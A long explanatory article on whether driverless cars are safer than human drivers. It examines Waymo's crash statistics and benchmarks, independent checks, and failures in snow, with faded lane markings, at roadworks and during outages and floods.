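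Conventional software can have a tail like this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once every 5,000 years of running.

The example may be too pessimistic about machine learning, because retraining a model on one unusual scene may help it with similar ones. If each fix removed a hundred related hazards instead of one, halving the remaining risk would take only about 140 million miles. But fixes can do less than intended, as Waymo's June 2026 update for freeway construction zones did. Reducing the risk may depend more on how well each fix carries over to other situations than on how many miles the fleet drives.

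### Simulation, scenario tests and near misses

Developers have several ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for deaths, but each depends on an assumption about how test results relate to performance on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI evaluation lacks the theories needed to get "from something measured to something useful".

Simulation makes it practical to test a vehicle over many more miles. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but said the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each result was right. A driving simulator must also produce realistic sensor data, include rare events in the right proportions and make other road users behave believably. Running the simulator for longer does not show whether it meets these requirements. If there is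 a 1% chance that it leaves out a deadly hazard, that chance is still 1% after a billion simulated miles without a failure. The simulations of Ariane 5's flight had this weakness because they left out the real inertial reference units.

Scenario tests save time by putting the car straight into difficult situations. Suppose a car meets a certain situation once in a million miles and causes a death in one of every thousand such encounters. That is one death per billion miles, and a tester would have to drive three billion miles without a death to show that the rate is no higher than that. If the tester stages the situation instead, about 3,000 runs without a fatal failure are enough. But the tester has to know how often the situation occurs on real roads and must make the staged version realistic. The results also can't support a claim about the car's overall death rate unless the list of situations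 is complete, which is impossible because nobody can list 20,000 hazards that have not yet appeared.

Waymo used this approach to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because none are in the set.

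Near misses and minor crashes happen often enough to measure quickly. To estimate deaths from them, a developer has to assume that the ratio of deaths to these events is stable. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 71 reported injuries for each death among American drivers in 2013, but that ratio reflects human mistakes, and driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions made up about 43% of the crashes that set off an airbag, compared with about 13% in the human benchmark. Driverless cars could therefore have more or fewer deaths per injury than human drivers.

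Some failures also give no warning. A car that detects a stopped lorry late will brake hard, and the developer can record a near miss. If the car never detects the lorry, it does not brake, and the crash may be the first sign of the fault.

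## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers on average?

Several research teams have compared injury crashes, and all found that Waymo's cars had far fewer per mile than people driving in the same cities. The size of the difference depends on which human drivers a study uses as its benchmark. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for researchers to compare deaths. These findings apply only to Waymo, because no other American operator publishes enough mileage data for the same calculation.

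### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo drove its 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that over the same distance, human drivers would have been in 55 more crashes that caused serious injury or death, 841 more that caused any injury, and 357 more in which an airbag went off. The counts below, including the three serious crashes mentioned earlier, follow from these differences and Waymo's published percentage reductions.

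| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The last column gives the range of true reductions consistent with the counts, assuming the human figure is exact. As a check, multiplying Waymo's published human crash rate for each city by Waymo's mileage there and adding the results gives 57 expected crashes for the first row and 1,024 for the second.

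The first row has the widest range because it depends on only three crashes. Missing police reports could raise that count, but even six crashes would be a 90% reduction. The count seems to have stayed at three for some time. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million, both of which imply three crashes. Over the 100 million miles after the 170 million mark, human drivers would have been in about 20 more crashes.

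### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Companies that run driverless cars must report to NHTSA every crash in which an airbag goes off or anyone alleges an injury. The best records of human crashes come from the police, who never hear about many of them. Waymo therefore has to adjust the human figures for unreported crashes before comparing them with its own.

It starts with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so it weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. If a third of its miles in a city are downtown, the downtown crash rate gets a third of the weight in that city's benchmark.

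NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half to correct for this. The correction comes from national data and may not fit every city, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

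The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with a Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

As well as ignoring fault, Waymo classes each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside its car.

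The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo describes the comparison as covering only surface streets. Waymo does not say outright whether the 271.3 million miles include its limited freeway driving. If they do, the expected number of human crashes is slightly too high. Even if a tenth of the miles were driven on freeways without a crash, the reduction in injury crashes on surface streets would still be about 80%.

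Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper from the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. That figure has barely changed since then, although the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

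### An outside check, and the problem of San Francisco

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has also compared driverless cars with human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), accounts for unreported crashes differently, by removing minor crashes from the driverless figures and leaving the human figures unchanged. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported each one to the police.

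Only 22% of the crashes met that test, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. No one died in any of the Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the lack of deaths is very weak evidence that Waymo cars have fewer fatal crashes.

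The study is not completely independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied the mileage data, and two of the authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. But the authors decided for themselves which crashes to count, and a different method led to a similar result.

Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the difference, and the study's data give this some support. More than half of the police-reported crashes in the San Francisco region involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as would be expected if many minor crashes around San Francisco went unrecorded. However, Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting crashes could also contribute to this gap. For injury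 crashes alone, the reduction in San Francisco was 76%, based on only five Waymo crashes.

San Francisco also strongly affects Waymo's own figures. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. The IIHS rate for human drivers in the region is 1.28, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks are within a few percent of each other after this correction.

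The gap probably exists because the IIHS team used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle. But San Francisco accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers across the five areas, so the overall result depends heavily on the human crash rate used for that city. Using the IIHS rate there would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%.

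### Insurance claims

Neither method shows who was to blame. Liability claims are better evidence of blame, because people make them against the insurer of the vehicle they hold responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas.

Jang notes in the paper on insurance rates that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Those were 88% and 92% fewer than would be expected from human drivers, who would have had about 25 injury claims. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

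The Swiss Re team also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. This suggests that little of Waymo's advantage comes from the better safety equipment in newer cars.

### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the number of crashes on today's roads, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. That is a reasonable answer to the narrower question of how the cars affect crash numbers, but it doesn't establish whether they are safer than a careful driver, or by how much.

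The time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet does about four times as much of its driving overnight as the average person, when crash risk is higher. The mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for this.

Empty cars are a more serious problem. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, have fallen by the same 82%.

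*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect of empty cars using driverless crashes from all American operators. Someone was hurt in 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in the share of crashes causing injury between driverless cars and human drivers.

If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones in Jang's data, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 72%. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco as well would lower it to about 54%, which would still put Waymo's rate at less than half the human rate. This estimate is deliberately harsh because it ignores the injuries avoided when a car is empty.

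Robotaxis could also add traffic by driving around between passengers, which Teoh and colleagues say might reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before crashes rose, which it considers unrealistic. That figure understates the increase required, because at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

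Finally, Waymo chooses where to operate and maps those places in advance. Matching the benchmark to the same streets makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Results in new cities are encouraging so far, and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, said the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. Insurers would be more cautious. Jang's model for setting rates gives a city's own crash record a weight of only 12% to 46% and bases the rest of the estimate on other data.

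### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's advantage varies a lot with the type of crash. These are its figures for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
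| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo car. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were struck 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

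Jang compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so the comparison includes every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. A language model read the companies' descriptions and sorted the crashes into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of crashes involving human drivers.

Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 19% to 56% of the share among human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers hit other vehicles as often as they are struck.

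This fits Waymo's results, but it cannot show that the cars are safer, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types. The language model that sorted the crashes chose the right type in about 74% of the cases that Jang could check, though further tests suggested that such errors do not explain the shortage of single-vehicle crashes.

One of Jang's checks also raises a question about the IIHS study. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model recognised this in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the point of view of the companies, which write the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text when they judged that Waymo was not the main contributor to 54 of its 64 crashes. Human readers may be harder to sway, but the 54-crash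 figure deserves less confidence than the crash rates.

### One company's record

Data on driverless cars may mostly reflect Waymo's record. When Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 that companies had reported as having no driver, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Cruise, which General Motors owned, also ran cars with nobody inside, but listed them as having a remote operator.

Cruise's record looks worse than Waymo's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations that month.

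Even Waymo's record reflects both its software and its remote staff, because the cars can request help from them in confusing situations.

No comparable crash rate exists for driverless services other than Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so it is impossible to know how common crashes are for anyone but Waymo. The institute counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024, but none occurred in driverless operation, so they are not evidence about the safety of Zoox's driverless service in 2026. Tesla's robotaxis present the same problem, and NHTSA's reporting rule does not cover Chinese companies' services in China. These fleets could be safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

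Independent testing is one way to learn about a system without relying on the operator's mileage data. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The tests took place in a simulated town in daylight and fair weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

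The first part resembled a driving test, with 14 skills such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The team tested each skill in dozens of versions, running each version three times, and a single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It stopped safely for people at crosswalks, but it hit people crossing elsewhere in 79% of the test cases.

In the second part, Autoware drove whole trips among simulated human drivers. Crashes are rare in realistic traffic, so the team made the other drivers behave dangerously more often than real people do, then corrected for this in the results. For example, if a dangerous move happened a thousand times as often as in real traffic, each crash it caused would count as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human average of three per million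 miles.

Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result can't be used to judge the robotaxis now on the road. It does show how dangerous a car can be even when its software is designed to drive without a human. The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 at the Mcity track using version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which requires human supervision. The car passed both skills they tested, one involving another vehicle and one involving a vulnerable road user, but two skills are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

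## Why do snow, worn markings and roadworks defeat systems that usually work?

Waymo recorded its low crash rate on surface streets in five areas that get little or no snow. Snow, worn paint and roadworks are harder because they hide or contradict the cues that show where a car should go. Human drivers lose many of the same cues, but they can often work out what to do from other drivers' behaviour or a road worker's wave.

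### What snow does

Lane lines are usually white paint on dark asphalt, and a thin layer of snow makes both white. Snow also fills the gutter beside the kerb, so the small step that LiDAR normally detects becomes a smooth slope. A plough may leave a bank of snow a metre or two inside the real edge of the road. Even when the sensors are working perfectly, there may be no lane line or kerb for them to detect.

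Falling snow interferes with LiDAR more directly. The sensor sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the reflection to measure distance. A snowflake reflects some of that light, and the sensor records a point there. Enough of these points can look like a solid object. The flakes also scatter light on its way to a more distant pedestrian, whose reflection may then be too weak to detect.

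Software can filter out snow by deleting isolated points, because snowflakes leave scattered points and solid objects leave dense ones. But a distant pedestrian in dark clothes may also leave only a few points, so a filter strict enough to remove all the snow could remove the pedestrian too.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) added simulated snow at five strengths to KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from German roads, and tested detectors trained only on the clean recordings. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the cars with few false alarms. A LiDAR detector called PV-RCNN scored about 84 on the clean recordings and about 52 in the simulated snow. Two detectors that combined LiDAR with camera images started at a similar level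 and fell to about 35. Adding a camera did not protect them, because the snow degraded both sensors.

Simulated snow only approximates real snow, and training on snowy data would probably recover some of the loss. The result is best read as evidence of the risk of using a detector in snow when it was trained in clear weather.

Snow also changes how the car moves. Once the brakes are on, the distance a car needs to stop is roughly

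d = v² ÷ 2μg

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between the tyres and the road. At 30 mph, a car needs about 13 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7), 46 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2) and 92 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). To stop within 13 metres on packed snow, it would have to be doing no more than 16 mph. Friction is hard to measure before the tyres start to slip, so the software has to estimate it from the look of the road or drive slowly enough for the worst case.

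Other drivers adapt to snow in ways that no map records. On a snow-covered road with three lanes, they often form two, following the ruts that earlier vehicles left. A robotaxi that located the painted lanes to the centimetre and stayed in one of them could straddle both streams of traffic and obstruct them, even though its position would be legally correct.

### Maps, radar, tyre tracks and wipers

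One way to replace the missing cues is to use a detailed map that stores the positions of the lanes and of landmarks such as buildings and signposts. The car can match the landmarks it detects above the snow to the map, then calculate where the buried lane is. This works less well in open country, where there are few landmarks, and beside high snowbanks, which hide some landmarks and add shapes that are not on the map. The map also cannot show that a crew closed a lane an hour ago unless somebody has updated it.

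Falling snow affects radar much less. Radar's wavelength is about four millimetres, thousands of times longer than that of LiDAR's infrared light, so most of the signal passes the flakes. But radar cannot detect paint, and its resolution is low. A unit that can only separate objects at least two degrees apart cannot reliably determine which of two neighbouring lanes a vehicle is in at 100 metres. Many driver-assistance systems have also discounted radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and manhole covers produce so many of them. This reduces false braking but makes the systems more likely to miss a stopped car or a barrier.

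The car can also follow the vehicle ahead or its tracks. This is close to what people do, and it puts the car where other drivers expect it. It fails when the road is empty, the vehicle ahead turns off, or the tracks lead into a driveway.

Heaters, wipers and washers can clear a sensor's window but not the snow in the air beyond it. Spray from a lorry may also cover the window again faster than these devices can clean it.

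These aids also tend to fail together. Within a few minutes, a heavy snowstorm can hide landmarks, coat the sensors and reduce the traffic that would leave tracks.

### Waymo's snow programme

Waymo combines most of these methods. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a sixth-generation system that uses cameras, radar and LiDAR with heating elements and automatic cleaning. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and it reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. It also uses the behaviour of other road users, and each car shares data on conditions with the rest of the fleet in its city.

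By October 2025, the company had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also practised losing traction on closed courses and simulated rare events, such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

Those snow miles are useful for training but far too few to measure safety. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers in its five areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about a third of an injury crash over 90,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars matched even this fair-weather rate, Waymo would need to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash.

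As of October 2025, Waymo listed Detroit, Denver and Washington as snowy cities where its operations were growing, but it did not name any city where passengers could ride through snow. It said that it would expand with "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", which would allow it to park the fleet during a storm. The announcement therefore does not establish that anyone, even in a city Waymo serves, will be able to hail one of its cars in a snowstorm in the winter of 2026.

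### When the clearest line is the wrong one

Snow usually hides all the lines on a stretch of road. Wear can be more misleading, because it may remove one line and leave another that leads somewhere else. A system that steers by lane lines looks for long, thin, continuous shapes and fits a path between them. If the correct line has faded, the best match may be an old line that a road crew failed to remove, a tar seam or the edge of an exit lane. The software can then produce a path that is smooth and plausible but wrong.

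*CLRNet* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a lane detector of the same name on CULane, a set of images from Beijing that includes about 35,000 for testing. One category of these images covers roads with no clearly visible lines, where people marked the lanes from context. Detectors are graded by F1 score, which combines the share of real lanes that the detector finds with the share of its reported lanes that are real. The largest version of CLRNet scored about 94 on ordinary roads and about 55 on roads without clear lines. Its overall score of about 80 largely obscures this gap.

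CLRNet's drop of nearly 40 points on the "no line" images shows how much a camera-based lane detector depends on visible paint, although those images also include roads that never had paint. CLRNet processed one image at a time and had no map, so a robotaxi should do much better.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left, separated from the through lanes by a *gore*, a paved triangle with a concrete barrier at its far end. The lines on either side of a gore spread apart from a point, and once they are far enough apart, the space between them can look like a lane.

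The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described what happened next in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020). The line between the Tesla's lane and the gore had faded. The car's vision system probably lost track of that line and picked up the clearer one on the far side of the gore. About seven seconds before the crash, the Tesla began to steer left. It had been following another vehicle at about 65 mph, below the 75 mph its driver had set. In the gore there was no vehicle ahead, so it sped up from about 62 mph to about 71 mph in the last three seconds.

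The Tesla hit the crash attenuator, a cushion designed to absorb the force of a car hitting the barrier. The driver, Walter Huang, died of his injuries. The forward-collision warning did not sound and the automatic brakes did not engage, because Tesla had not designed those systems to detect an object like the attenuator.

Huang did not brake or steer. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. The NTSB blamed the limits of Autopilot, Huang's distraction and his overreliance on the system, and said Tesla's driver monitoring was ineffective. The attenuator had been damaged in another crash 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it, which made his injuries worse.

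Huang had accepted responsibility for supervising Autopilot and knew exactly where it went wrong, yet he was not watching when it did so again. His responsibility and his knowledge of the fault are one defence of Autopilot, but his case also shows how weak a safeguard supervision can be. Autopilot gave no warning either, because a system that has locked on to the wrong line may not detect a problem.

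### Can a car tell when it cannot see?

The American investigation into Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), centres on the same issue. The version sold to the public is also Level 2. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras. It added software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility is degrading the cameras' performance and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024, after crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis and raised the estimated number of vehicles from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The agency is investigating the software's failure to detect degraded visibility and "to warn the driver appropriately".

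The agency has linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the problem and is examining six more, according to Just Auto. In several of the crashes it reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla analysed the crashes and found that a later software update might have affected only three of the nine if the cars had had it.

An engineering analysis is normally the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. Electrek reports that the agency typically finishes one within 18 months, which would put the deadline for this one at about September 2027. In the latest formal step, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data on whether FSD alerts drivers early enough for them to respond.

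The investigation concerns whether FSD detects when its cameras cannot provide a clear enough view. FSD depends on the driver to take over at that point, so if it fails to detect the problem, the driver may get no warning, or get it too late to act. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog, and people also crash when the sun is in their eyes.

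### Thirteen closed lanes, then three more

Roadworks combine several of these problems. Old lines remain beside temporary ones, cones override both, and the layout can change overnight. Waymo has mapped its service areas in detail and uses three kinds of sensor, yet its cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes.

The table follows the events of 2026. Details up to June come from the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA and amended on 2 July. Those for November come mainly from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

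| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
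| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo has paused driverless freeway trips nationwide |

Waymo had restricted freeway driving once before 18 May. After the Phoenix incidents, it kept restrictions in place until it had made changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The Bay Area incidents happened about four weeks after the company began reviewing those in Phoenix.

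In the Phoenix incidents, the cars did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area incidents, they drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that either the software failed to recognise the construction zone or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged.

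The second reason is a fault in planning, which better sensors would not correct. Planning software typically gives each possible path penalties and chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 60 for moving close to a merging lorry and 50 for crossing a line of cones. The car will go through the cones even if it has detected every one. Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 70 would prevent this but could cause trouble elsewhere, for instance when a police officer is directing traffic through a gap in the cones.

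Waymo's June remedy addressed both reasons. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and to let remote staff give more help if a car entered them. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return to freeways on 29 July.

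The remedy did not prevent the incident on US 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV also cited the incident on Interstate 280, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

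Waymo replied that the US 101 incident caused no collision or injury and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The June update may well have helped, since the recall report lists 13 incursions in less than six weeks before it, while the DMV singled out only the three on US 101 when it imposed the ban. But nobody can calculate any improvement without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update. Human drivers are not a high standard for comparison, since roughly 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones. The DMV's concern is also reasonable, because three cars drove into a closed lane at freeway speed on the same day, and a car that does this may encounter workers on foot.

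The ban covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says it will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It has since recalled its whole driverless fleet, at the end of November.

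### One mistake, many cars

The incursions came in groups of five, seven and three cars. If each car had a one in 10,000 chance of entering a particular closure, 50 cars passed it, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of three or more entering would be about one in 50 million. The groups make sense only if the mistakes were not independent, and the cars in these incidents were running much the same software and meeting the same cones and signs.

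A fleet can also fail together even when each car behaves reasonably. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

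A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which keeps about eight assistants busy. During a blackout, each car drives for ten minutes before it needs help again. The assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

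Doubling the staff would still leave about 600 cars waiting. The better solution is to have the cars request help less often. After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

Heavy rain caused a similar failure on 18 November 2026. In Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026), a Waymo car stops in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco and blocks one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over more than ten times in 90 minutes and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another car disabled at a different junction. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but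 still had to suspend the whole service at about 11 a.m.

Human drivers had trouble that morning too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater. But when people meet a flooded street, some turn round, some edge through and a few get stuck. When hundreds of cars share a rule that is slightly too cautious or too bold, it affects all of them at once.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because the company can correct every car at once. A driving school could not teach thousands of people a new lesson as quickly, or ensure that they all remembered it. On 20 April 2026, the day a Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company restricted where and when all 3,791 of its driverless cars could operate. The June roadworks update reached 3,871 cars in two weeks.

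The benefit depends on whether the correction is right and covers enough cases. The flood restrictions were only an interim remedy. On 20 May, a month after the restrictions took effect, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Waymo could apply the restrictions quickly, but they could only exclude flooded places that its forecasts and maps identified in time.

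### Leaving the operational design domain in the middle of a trip

A company can refuse to start a trip when the weather is outside its car's ODD. The problem is harder when fog forms, a street floods or the traffic lights go out during a trip. A car that cannot continue then has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop.

An empty parking space is a nearly ideal place for an automated car to stop, but a live freeway lane is dangerous, especially in the conditions that make such a car stop. Suppose a car halts in fog, and a driver approaching at 65 mph first sees it from 100 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the approaching car travels 44 metres before it begins to brake. It then needs another 62 metres to stop on dry asphalt, a total of 106 metres, so it hits the stationary car. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it would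 need about 150 metres in total.

Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road, which is normally the safer choice. Its software had failed to recognise that she was underneath, so the car dragged her and made her injuries worse.

Waymo's experience with floods shows the same trade-off. In April, a car detected water and kept going when it should have stopped. In November, a car stopped in front of water and blocked the lane other drivers needed. A developer can set the software to stop more or less readily, but either setting will be wrong on some streets unless the car can judge how deep the water is and how stopping will affect the traffic behind it.

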